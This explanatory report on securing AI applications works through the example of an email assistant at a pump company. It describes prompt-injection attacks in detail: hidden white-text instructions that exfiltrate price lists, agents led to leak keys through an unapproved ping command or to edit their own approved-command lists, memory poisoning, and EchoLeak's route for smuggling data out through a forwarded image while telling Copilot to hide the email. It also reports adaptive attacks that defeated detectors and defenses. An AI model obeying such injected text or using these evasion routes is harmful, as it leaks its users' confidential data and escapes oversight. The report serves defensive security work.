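# Securing AI applications as whole systems: identity, permissions, data and connected services

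## What an AI application consists of

An AI application is a model together with the software, data, credentials and services it works with. In most current applications, the model is a large language model, a program that predicts, piece by piece, what comes next in a sequence of text. On its own, the model can only produce text, but an application can give it access to files, mail, databases or a terminal. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) says this access "can convert text-generation failures into external side effects". AI application security studies those effects and the parts of the application they pass through.

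Suppose Alice looks after customer accounts at a company that sells industrial pumps. Her employer has given her an AI assistant that can read and send email, search the company's documents and update customer records. A supplier, Norland, emails about a delivery of castings. In one request, Alice asks the assistant to read Norland's latest email, check whether the contract allows late delivery, and put the new date in the record of the customer waiting for the pumps.

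### One request, step by step

Her sentence first goes to an ordinary program, the orchestrator, which builds the prompt, the whole text that the model receives as input. The orchestrator includes the developers' standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, Alice's sentence and any earlier messages between her and the assistant. Many applications also fetch material at this point. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant built into programs such as Word, the software first looks up relevant data belonging to the user's organization, a step that Microsoft calls grounding. The prompt can then include text from files and other content that Copilot has found, so the model may receive many pages even if the user typed only one line.

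A tool is a function that the model can ask the application to run. Alice's assistant has four: one searches mail, one sends it, one searches documents and one updates customer records. The model receives a description of each, with the arguments it takes, and never the code behind it. Nor does it run anything. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the usual loop. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments. The application's code runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs something other than a tool request, normally an answer for the user. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers, so part of the loop can take place outside the systems of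 the company that built the application.)

For Alice, the first output is a request to search for mail from Norland. The orchestrator hands it to a connector, the software link between the assistant and the mail service. The connector holds a credential and presents it so that the mail service will accept the request. Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for joining AI applications to tools and data. The mail service returns mail in which Norland says it will ship on 14 March instead of 1 March.

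The model next outputs a search for the contract's terms on late delivery. The search goes to the retrieval pipeline, which has already indexed the company's documents. According to Microsoft, Copilot's index matches both words and meaning, so a search for "late delivery" can find a clause about postponed shipment. The pipeline returns a passage that lets Norland postpone by up to three weeks if it gives written notice. The model then outputs a request to change the date in the customer's record, and a second connector carries it out. Finally, the model outputs a short reply telling Alice what has happened.

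An application that works this way is an agent, meaning a model that calls tools repeatedly to carry out a task for someone. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing in nearly the same words, and its first example is also a search through recent mail. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the pattern more abstractly. The system takes in instructions, fetches further context based on them, processes the results, may take an action, and responds. Each fetch can shape the next step. If Norland had written that it would ship on time, the model would have had no reason to look at the contract.

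The application logs all of this only if its developers have set it up to do so. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C suggests recording enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. An attacker will probably need several tries, and failed calls may reveal the early ones. Such detailed logs also contain Norland's mail and part of the contract, so they are another place where the company stores confidential text.

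### Instructions and data in one stream

By the time the model outputs a request to change the record, its prompt contains the developers' standing instructions, Alice's request, the mail from somebody at Norland and the contract written by a lawyer. The orchestrator stores these as separate, labelled messages, but the model processes them as a single sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of text that each have a number.

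In harmony, for example, the format that OpenAI (2025) documented for its gpt-oss models, the labelled messages become one sequence. Every message has one of five roles: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. Special tokens mark the start of a message, the boundary between its header and content, and its end. The token that opens a message has the ID 200006, which appears in the same list of numbers as the words around it. Alice's sentence would arrive under the role "user", and Norland's mail under the name of the mail tool.

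The labels do influence OpenAI's models, which learned the format in training. The company's guide ranks the roles in case their instructions conflict, with system messages first and tool output last. But the models have only learned a tendency to follow this ranking, and no separate mechanism checks that they do. Similarly, according to the guide, describing an output format in the prompt influences what the model produces, but guaranteeing that format takes additional code that restricts the tokens the model can choose.

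A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Inside the model, as David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". With a database, by contrast, a program can send a command separately from the values to use in it, and the database engine will then never treat a value as a command.

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is possible because of that single stream. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the application, as when Alice, or someone using her unlocked laptop, tells the assistant to ignore its developers' rule against mailing contracts to outsiders.

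An attacker can carry out indirect injection without access to the application, by putting instructions in content that the application will fetch. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, arguing that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They listed ways to deliver the instructions: web pages that a search would return, mail sent to someone whose assistant processes it, text invisible to human readers, and images. They added that an assistant able to both read and send mail could pass an injection on to other people, much as a computer worm spreads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview.

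Someone at Norland, or someone who has broken into Norland's mail account, could do the same to Alice by adding a line in white type on a white background below the delivery notice. The line gives an instruction to find the prices this company pays other suppliers and mail them to a specified address. If Alice opens the mail, she sees only the delivery notice, but the mail tool returns both the notice and the hidden line, and both go into the prompt. Such attempts do not always work. When one does, the model's next output is a search for price lists, which the orchestrator runs as it ran the earlier search for the contract.

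That hidden line contains no request for forbidden content. Alice's assistant is meant to search documents and send mail, but the request to do so didn't come from Alice. This is one reason to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety policies. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as at most one form or goal of injection, since an attacker may also use injection to take data or misuse a tool.

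Instructions in fetched text can also be legitimate. Norland might write that the dates in the attached schedule replace those in the letter, and Alice would want the assistant to use the schedule's dates. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents need to be able to follow such instructions, because tool documentation consists of outside instructions, and a user who gives a vague task expects the agent to fill in the details from what it finds. They distinguish a welcome adjustment from an injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

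### Who is asking, and what they may do

Most of the vocabulary for controlling access is fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a principal as the entity that a system grants authorizations to and can therefore hold accountable. Alice is a principal, and a program can be one too. Authenticating means verifying who is making a request, as Alice's company does when she signs in with her password and phone. Authorizing means granting a principal access to something. The customer database checks authorization when it determines whether Alice may change a delivery date.

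Authentication and authorization can fail separately. If a thief signs in with Alice's password and phone, authentication has failed, and the database will correctly give the thief whatever Alice is allowed to see. If a colleague signs in with their own account and can open salary files they shouldn't see, authorization has failed even though authentication worked. Each document in the company's store has an access control list, which records who may read or change it, and an error in that list is an authorization error.

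An assistant adds a complication because the mail service now receives requests from both Alice and a program acting for her. NIST defines authentication as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", which covers both.

Giving the assistant Alice's password would be a crude way to let it into her mailbox. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) describes the problems. A program given the password has to store it and can then do far more than its job needs. Alice cannot shut out one program without changing the password, which shuts out all the others too. A break-in at any of those programs exposes the password and everything it protects.

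OAuth is the standard by which a user or organization grants a program limited access to a service without handing over a password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the version that the newer draft would replace, used the example of a printing service that needs someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. For Alice's mail it would typically go like this:

1. The assistant sends Alice's browser to an authorization server, here her company's sign-in page, with a request to read her mail.
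2. Alice signs in there and approves the request. Her password never passes through the assistant.
3. The server sends her browser back to the assistant with a temporary code. The assistant proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
4. The connector presents the token to the mail service with each request, and the mail service checks that it is valid before it answers.

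An access token is a short piece of data that represents the access Alice granted. It has a scope, which specifies the kind of access, and an expiry time. Hardt and colleagues want access tokens to be short-lived so that a leaked one does limited damage. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for a new access token so that Alice doesn't have to approve it again at every expiry. The assistant never sends the refresh token to the mail service. OAuth determines what a program may do, but it does not by itself establish who the user is. Applications that need the user's identity use a further protocol built on top of OAuth, such as OpenID Connect.

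The connector attaches these tokens to the model's tool requests, so the model doesn't need access to them. An attacker who can steer the model can therefore use a token without seeing it, by getting the model to make a tool request.

The damage such a request can do depends on how much access the token grants. Least privilege is the rule that a principal should have only the access its present task needs. Jerome Saltzer's 1974 wording, quoted in Seamons's lecture slides, is "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists separate scopes for Gmail, including gmail.readonly for reading and gmail.compose for drafting and sending, and Google tells developers to choose the narrowest scope that meets their needs. Alice's request about Norland doesn't involve sending mail, so the read-only scope would cover the mail part of it.

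It would also cover every other message in her mailbox, although the task requires only one email from one supplier. Narrower permissions are hard to prepare in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no other access to GitLab or to the user's browser session. Nobody could have listed those permissions before the user typed the request. A phone app performs a fixed set of tasks, so its maker can work out its permissions beforehand, but Alice may ask for something different each time.

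### The confused deputy

Suppose all of these checks work, but Norland's hidden line still reaches the model. The document store receives a search for price lists with a valid token issued for Alice, who is allowed to read price lists, so it returns them. If the assistant also has permission to send mail, the mail service also accepts the token and sends the prices outside the company.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The name dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a firm that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory so that it could keep statistics there. Users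 could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not find a line of code to blame. The compiler was supposed to write output to the file the user named, and this had been safe until someone gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler drew authority from both the user who ran it and its own license to write in the directory. It "serves two masters" and had no way to state which authority it was using for which job. Alice's assistant has a similar problem because it acts with her authority on text that may come from anyone who can send her mail. A compiler takes the file name in one known place, but an instruction to a language model can appear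 anywhere in the prompt, in any wording. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" for which there may be no complete fix.

David C also proposes estimating the danger by assuming the worst that could follow if the attacker had the tools directly. Alice's company can go through the application part by part and ask what could happen to the company if an attacker wrote the model's next output, and which part would prevent it. The question applies regardless of how the attacker managed it or how likely that was, and it also covers mistakes by the model. For example, the output might be an email to a stranger with the contract attached. The mail service would reject it if the assistant's token allowed only reading, but would send it if the token allowed sending and nothing else blocked it. If the output were a new delivery address in the customer's record, the database would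 accept it from anyone entitled to edit the record, including Alice. The output might also call no tool and just tell Alice that the contract lets Norland deliver whenever it likes, in which case the only remaining check is whether Alice opens the contract herself.

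## Where the trust boundary belongs and how it is drawn

A trust boundary is a line between two sides that do not deserve equal trust, so an application must check data or requests that cross it. Alice's company plainly needs one between itself and Norland, but it is less obvious which side the model belongs on. If the company counts the model among its own trusted software, it can put a rule in the prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Otherwise, it has to assume that the prompt only makes the right behavior more likely, and some other component has to enforce the rule. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a growing line of research that treats the model as untrusted.

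### What a security rule relies on

A system's trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a security rule to hold. "Trusted" means only that the rule depends on these parts, whether or not they deserve it. Suppose Alice's company has a rule against mailing contracts to outsiders. If the rule exists only as a sentence in the developers' standing instructions, it depends on the model, and so on anyone who can get text into the prompt. If the company's mail gateway refuses outgoing messages that contain a contract, the rule depends on the gateway, and the model could output anything at all without breaking it. (The gateway then has to recognize a contract that somebody has pasted into the body of a message, which is harder than spotting an attachment.)

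Christodorescu and colleagues give the no-execute bit as an example of a dependable base. This processor feature marks a region of memory as data, and the processor will not run anything stored there. An attacker who gets code into that region cannot run it from there, however good the code is.

A reference monitor is the component that checks each request against the rules. Every request must pass through it, the programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be simple enough for people to verify. Two of the eleven attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues collected exploited products that failed one of the first two requirements. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked a person to approve many of the commands that could send data to unknown domains, but by mistake it let one network command, ping, run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could therefore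 make the agent read a secret key and send it out through ping. Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, kept its list of pre-approved commands in a settings file that the agent could edit, so injected instructions could add commands to the list.

A language model fails the third requirement because nobody can inspect the billions of learned numbers that determine its behavior and establish that it will always refuse a forbidden request. In this report, "enforcement point" therefore means a component outside the model that allows or refuses requests.

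### Why agents strain the old methods

Moving the checks outside the model leaves some problems unsolved. Christodorescu and colleagues describe four difficulties in applying established security methods to agents, the first being that agents are built on probabilistic models. If a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%. The same prompt can also produce different outputs on different runs. And because a model computes with continuous quantities, attackers can use search and optimization to find text that looks harmless but still gets through. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build a provable defense on such a model.

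Permissions that depend on the task cause trouble when the task changes. Suppose Alice follows her request about the castings with another, "Write to the customer and apologize." The assistant now needs permission to send one message, and some component has to determine that while Norland's mail is still in the prompt. If a model uses the whole prompt to determine it, hidden text in the mail can influence the permissions. The orchestrator could clear the prompt first, which is safer, but the assistant would then lose the new delivery date and have to look it up again.

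It can also be hard to find a place to check permissions. Android can check them when apps request protected services, because each request has a clear meaning. But some agents work by clicking and typing on a screen, and a rule about clicks would be useless, since the same click might open a message or send one. ceLLMate, a research system for agents that use a web browser, checks the web requests that the clicks produce, because a request to post a comment can be told apart from a request to delete a project.

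The last difficulty is that agents need to take some instructions from what they read. Web browsers have had a similar problem for decades, since pages load scripts from other sites. A browser tracks which address each script came from and applies fixed rules to what the script can reach. Agents have no firm equivalent of either protection. Once Norland's text is in the prompt, it is hard to tell which source led to a later step, and only the model's training limits what the text can make the agent do.

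### Why databases got a fix

Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, into a web form and a badly written program inserts it into its own command. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely by keeping commands and values separate. Writing for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned that this remedy can't work for prompts because a model receives instructions and data in a single stream, so developers should plan for some injections to succeed.

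Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak* that checking the form of the input doesn't work either. A program can reject a delivery date that isn't a date, but it can't screen Norland's mail this way because mail has to be able to contain any sentence.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even if someone built a model that never obeyed instructions in fetched text, the text would still affect what the model did, because a model that uses data must produce output that depends on it. If a tool's description contains misleading examples of how to call the tool, the model may copy their arguments without obeying any instruction. Norland could state a false shipping date, and Alice's assistant would enter it.

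### How often injections succeed

Developers have tried to make models and prompts resist injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defenses, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally used either a fixed list of known attacks or generic automated attacks not adapted to the defense.

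Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, let the attacker adapt. Their automated attacks all repeat the same steps. A program proposes an attack, runs it against the defended system, scores the result and uses the most promising attempts to write the next ones. In one version, a language model rewrote earlier attacks after seeing how the target had responded. The researchers tested most of the injection defenses in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as mail and chat. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task, and the researchers checked successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

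Two of the defenses work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks text to show how far the model should trust it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with the standard attacks to 96% with the adaptive one. Four other products were detectors, separate models that classify text as safe or unsafe before or after the main model sees it. The adaptive attack beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office procedure, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate mail.

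The MELON defense runs the agent twice. On the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, the fetched text must have caused them, so MELON raises an alarm. An attack designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one designed with that knowledge succeeded 95% of the time by including text that told the model to behave well when summarizing.

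The researchers also offered $20,000 in prizes to more than 500 people, who together beat all 40 challenges. On a subset of tasks, the study compared people with the automated search. People found a successful attack every time, and the search found one 69% of the time. An automated attacker has since done better than people in at least one test. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of indirect-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

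These results do not measure how likely a stranger's mail is to take over Alice's assistant. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources an attack would require, allowing themselves plenty of computing power. They also gave the attacker each detector's confidence score, which an outsider writing to Alice would not normally see. They tested each defense mainly on its own, with models that are now old. Their study is still strong evidence that a defense's low success rate for attacks from a fixed list is a poor predictor of how it will perform against a determined attacker.

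Newer models resist prompt injection better. Developers now publish injection results in system cards, which accompany a model's release. The figures below are the developers' own, as reported by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the later *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*), VentureBeat, TechRepublic (*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*) and Cross (2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Gray Swan, a security firm, supplies some of the tests.

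| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Controlling a screen, no added safeguards | At least one success within 1 and 200 attempts | 17.8%, 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacker | Single attempts, without and with safeguards | 7.03%, 2.09% | VentureBeat |
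| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan benchmark | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Browser agent | Success across 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | OpenAI's indirect tests | Share of attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | OpenAI's indirect tests | Attacks not resisted | 2.87% | Cross |

The rows can't be used as a ranking because the attackers, tasks and units all differ. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, while 7.03% of single attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in another. A stronger attacker may explain the difference just as well as a weaker model.

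Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing.

Real attempts are not independent. At 4.7% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time, but the measured figure for Opus 4.5 was 63%. (The 1% example also gave 63%, but that is a coincidence.) The measured figure is probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks always succeeded in one scenario out of twenty and never in the other nineteen, the success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred. Repetition helps an attacker less than the simple formula suggests, but it still raised the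 success rate against Opus 4.5 thirteenfold.

If the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of some larger set, finding no successful attacks among them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The result is still remarkable for a browser agent, but attackers will look for scenarios that the sample missed.

### What hardening and outside checks each do

A skeptic of the untrusted-model assumption could argue that these rates keep falling and that this prevents real harm. Anthropic's tests of its browser extension support this. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and the share of attacks that worked against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% with the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards around it. The Hacker News (2026) reported a larger drop for one kind of direct injection that imitates the model's own reasoning. It worked more than 95% of the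 time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most people who try to inject instructions into Alice's assistant will not be a research team with unlimited computing power. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tried, recommend detectors as a limited way to stop unsophisticated attacks.

The second part of the reply is that checks outside the model are coarse. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent with permission to read mail. The agent can use that permission to summarize meeting notes or to collect password-reset links, and the mail service receives a valid request to read mail either way. Alice's mail gateway could limit the assistant to writing to existing customers, but it couldn't check whether the price in a letter to a customer is right.

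Shi and colleagues go further and offer a proof that fixed permissions cannot work. They imagine an agent that simulates an arbitrary computer program and deletes everything if the program ever finishes. Predicting whether this agent is safe would mean predicting whether the program finishes, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can do that. The proof rules out perfectly predicting what an arbitrary agent will request. An enforcement point doesn't need that prediction, because it can refuse the request to delete everything when the agent makes it. The objection about mail-reading still holds, since the enforcement point there has to allow a request that may be good or bad.

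They propose letting permissions vary with circumstances. Their formula multiplies a score for how far the system can trust the agent's current information by a score for its current plan, then divides the product by the riskiness of the action. If the result is above a high threshold, the action goes ahead. If it falls in a middle range, the user has to confirm the action, and below that the system refuses. This fits how people handle risk, but some component has to estimate the scores. If a language model does so, the trusted computing base includes the model again.

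A company has good reason to use the model most resistant to prompt injection, because fewer injections will succeed and the checks outside the model will have less to catch. It should still set the assistant's permissions as if that resistance had failed. A 2% success rate for injections may be tolerable when the worst result is a wrong date in one record, but it is a poor basis for letting the assistant send any document to any address.

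### Drawing the boundary for Alice's assistant

An architect who treats the model as untrusted can work out the rest from a diagram. The architect first lists the assets, meaning anything the company would mind losing or having altered. At Alice's company, these include price lists, contracts, customer records, mailboxes, the credentials in the connectors and the company's reputation as an email sender. The architect then lists the principals, including Alice, the assistant, the administrators who can change its settings and the outside companies that run parts of the service. Norland also goes on the diagram because its words reach the prompt, even though it has no account on the system.

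The architect then adds the data flows, drawing an arrow wherever text enters the prompt and wherever the model's output has an effect. Outputs include tool calls, the reply on Alice's screen, and anything the application stores and reads again later. In one attack collected by Christodorescu and colleagues, text in an untrusted document caused ChatGPT's Mac app to save malicious instructions in its long-term memory, and from then on the app kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker. A diagram of a single conversation would have missed the arrow from that memory into later prompts.

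The architect marks the arrows where trust changes, judging by who could have written the text rather than where the company stores it. Alice's mailbox belongs to the company, but outsiders wrote much of what is in it. A customer record may contain a comment that the customer typed into a web form. The architect also marks every arrow from the model, having decided to treat all model output as if an attacker might have written it.

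Each mark needs an enforcement point. For the request about the castings, the main crossings could look like this:

| Crossing | Enforcement point | What it can check | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland's mail enters the prompt | Orchestrator | Who sent it; whether it contains invisible text or remote images | Whether a visible sentence is there to mislead the model |
| The model requests a document | Document store | Whether Alice may read that document | Whether her request called for it |
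| The model requests a change to a record | Connector to the customer database | Which record and field; whether the value is a plausible date | Whether the date is true |
| The model requests an outgoing message | Mail gateway | The recipient and the attachments | Whether that recipient should have every fact in the message |
| The model's reply reaches Alice's screen | Program that displays the reply | Links, images and anything else that would load by itself | Whether the answer is right |

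Shi and colleagues place controls at similar points. They propose labeling each piece of text with its source as it enters, tracing its influence on the agent's plan, running a check when the agent asks for permission, and logging every transition.

The architect then assumes that the model is hostile and follows the arrows outward from it. A hostile model can request any document that Alice may read, including the price lists, and then try to mail them. If the gateway allows only customers' addresses, a message to a stranger fails, but a dishonest customer could still receive the prices. If the record connector also lets the assistant write in a notes field that customers can read on the company's website, the model can put the prices there. Limiting the connector to the date field would prevent that.

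The tracing stops when every path ends in a refusal or in an outcome the company can accept. If a path ends in something worse, the architect can remove the tool, restrict it, or have Alice confirm the action. The architect can also restructure the application so that untrusted text cannot affect certain steps, as research designs such as CaMeL do.

### Two quick tests and what they miss

Drawing a full diagram takes time, and two short tests have become popular for a first look. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes widely about prompt injection, calls one of them the lethal trifecta. It checks whether a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. If a system has all three, an attacker can use malicious text to make it send them the private data. Alice's assistant has all three because it reads contracts, receives mail from strangers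 and can send mail.

The trifecta is a test for data theft and doesn't cover other damage. Suppose the company removes the sending tool and blocks every other way to send data out. The assistant now passes the test, but a hidden instruction in Norland's mail could still make it change the delivery address of a customer's pumps.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, limits what an agent can do within one session. Without supervision, an agent should do no more than two of three things: process untrustworthy input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If the job needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or another reliable check should be in place. An assistant that reads Norland's mail and can view and edit customer records would break the rule without supervision, even if it cannot send anything.

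An agent that passes the Rule of Two can still be dangerous. One that answers inquiries from the public and has no access to private data would pass, but an injected instruction could make it send people false bank details from the company's own address. An agent that handles only internal records may also pass, and then delete half of them by mistake, with no attacker involved. The rule can also be too strict. If all Alice's assistant could do was move a delivery date by up to three weeks, it would fail on all three counts, although the worst result would be a wrong date that somebody could correct.

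Both tests also require whoever applies them to notice every input and output. A folder of internal documents may contain untrusted text that a colleague pasted there. Data may leave through a part of the application that nobody listed as a tool, as it did in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### EchoLeak, crossing by crossing

In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found a way to steal data from an organization by sending one email to an employee who used Copilot. They named it EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and it became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711. According to Reddy and Gujral, there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

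The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee never had to open the email or click on anything. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question that led it to retrieve the attacker's message. The data had to cross several boundaries between the attacker's outbox and the attacker's server, and most of them had a control.

**From the internet to the mailbox.** Ordinary mail filters check for spam and malicious attachments. This message was plain text that resembled business correspondence, and Reddy and Gujral assume that the filters would deliver it.

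Microsoft had a classifier between the mailbox and the prompt to detect injected instructions. The researchers worded the message as a request to its human reader, without mentioning an AI system, and the classifier let it pass. Nasr and colleagues later beat other detectors with similar texts.

**From the company's files to the prompt.** Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, so the file access checks allowed the request, as designed. Once a stranger's email and confidential files were both in the prompt, no control kept them apart. Aim Labs called this a scope violation. It is another case of the confused deputy problem, because Copilot used the employee's access on behalf of the person who wrote the email.

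Copilot had no tool for sending mail, so the attacker's text made the model put the confidential data inside a web address in its answer. Microsoft had a filter that removed links to outside sites. It recognized the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, but missed a second way.

**From the answer to the network.** A link would have needed a click, so the attacker's text asked for an image instead. The program displaying the answer would try to load the image automatically, sending its address and the data in it. A content security policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load material, applied at this crossing and would have blocked the attacker's site.

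The list of approved sites included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address a caller gave it. The policy allowed the image request because it went to Teams, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

The employee was unlikely to notice. The outsider's email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so nothing in the answer showed that the email had influenced it, and the image could be mistaken for a broken one.

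Willison described EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta, and all three parts were present. But a reviewer who checked a list of Copilot's tools could easily have missed the third part, a way to send data out, because the data escaped through an image.

Of the controls that failed, only the classifier made a probabilistic judgment about language. The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary software outside the model. The filter failed because it did not cover every form of link, and the list failed because it included a service that would forward requests anywhere. Being outside the model is therefore not enough to make a control reliable; it must also cover every path across the boundary, as a reference monitor must. Once engineers know of such gaps, they can fix them permanently by adding the second link notation to the filter or removing the forwarding service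 from the list, whereas even a better classifier will still miss some wording.

Reddy and Gujral recommend several defenses, beginning with a strict separation between outside mail and internal content. They suggest doing this partly by putting tags around external text and instructing the model never to follow commands between them. This closely resembles Spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues defeated more than 95% of the time, so tags alone would probably not have stopped a persistent attacker. Reddy and Gujral also report that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. That helps against a message that carries its own link, but a model can also write a new one in its answer. If the program that displays the answer never loads outside images automatically, an attacker can't use those image requests to send data out, whatever the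 mail says.

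## Identity: which agent is acting, and for whom

The customer database can apply different rules to people and programs only if it can tell them apart. If a request to change a delivery date includes only Alice's name, the database cannot restrict the assistant more than it restricts Alice. Which names the request includes depends on how the company connected the assistant. The company could let the assistant sign in as Alice, give it one account that it uses for every employee, or give it its own identity and proof that it is acting for her.

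### Three ways to connect the assistant

The easiest way to give the assistant access is to let it use Alice's login. She gives it her password or runs it on her laptop under her own user account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes both practices as common. If a date in a record later turns out to be wrong, the log shows that Alice changed the record at 10:02, but not whether she typed the date or the model produced it. The company also loses non-repudiation, the ability to show that a particular person carried out a transaction, because Alice can truthfully say that a program was using her account. Fisher and Galluzzo think this matters most for payments and health records.

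A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. If the assistant uses one for everybody, the log shows that the assistant changed a record but not who asked it to. The account also needs access to everything that any of its users might need, which weakens the permission check. Suppose Bob in the warehouse, who may not open contracts, asks the assistant what the company pays Norland. The document store receives the request from the service account, which may read contracts, and returns the price. The orchestrator could check Bob's permissions first, but then the document store depends on the orchestrator to do that correctly every time. Service accounts suit jobs that no particular user requested, such as indexing the company's documents overnight.

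If the assistant has its own identity and acts on Alice's behalf, the request identifies both of them. The database can then require that Alice is allowed to edit the record and that the assistant is allowed to change delivery dates. Without permission to delete customers, the assistant couldn't delete one for Alice, even though she can do it herself.

| Arrangement | What the log shows | What the permission check can use | How to shut the assistant out |
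|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's login | Alice changed the record | Alice's permissions | Change her password or end her sessions |
| Shared service account | The assistant changed the record | The account's permissions, which cover every user's needs | Disable it for everyone |
| Own identity, acting for Alice | The assistant changed the record for Alice | Alice's permissions and the assistant's | Disable one agent, or end its access for Alice alone |

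An ordinary OAuth sign-in only partly identifies who is acting. When Alice approves the assistant's access to her mail, the authorization server issues a token to a specific application, identified by its client ID. But all the company's employees may be using that same application, with many agents running inside it at once, so the client ID doesn't show which agent is acting. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South calls a client ID alone uninformative and insufficient as an agent's identity. South also reports that services often log an agent's requests exactly as they log the user's.

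### Two names in one token

An extension of OAuth called token exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, provides a standard way to put both names in a request. The assistant starts with two tokens, one from Alice's sign-in and one that proves its own identity. It sends both to the company's authorization server and specifies which service it wants to reach and what access it needs. The server checks the two tokens, checks that company policy lets this agent act for Alice, and issues a new token. For the customer database, the contents could be:

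```json
{
  "iss": "pump-company-sign-in",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "records.update",
  "exp": 1771927500,
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-7" }
}
```

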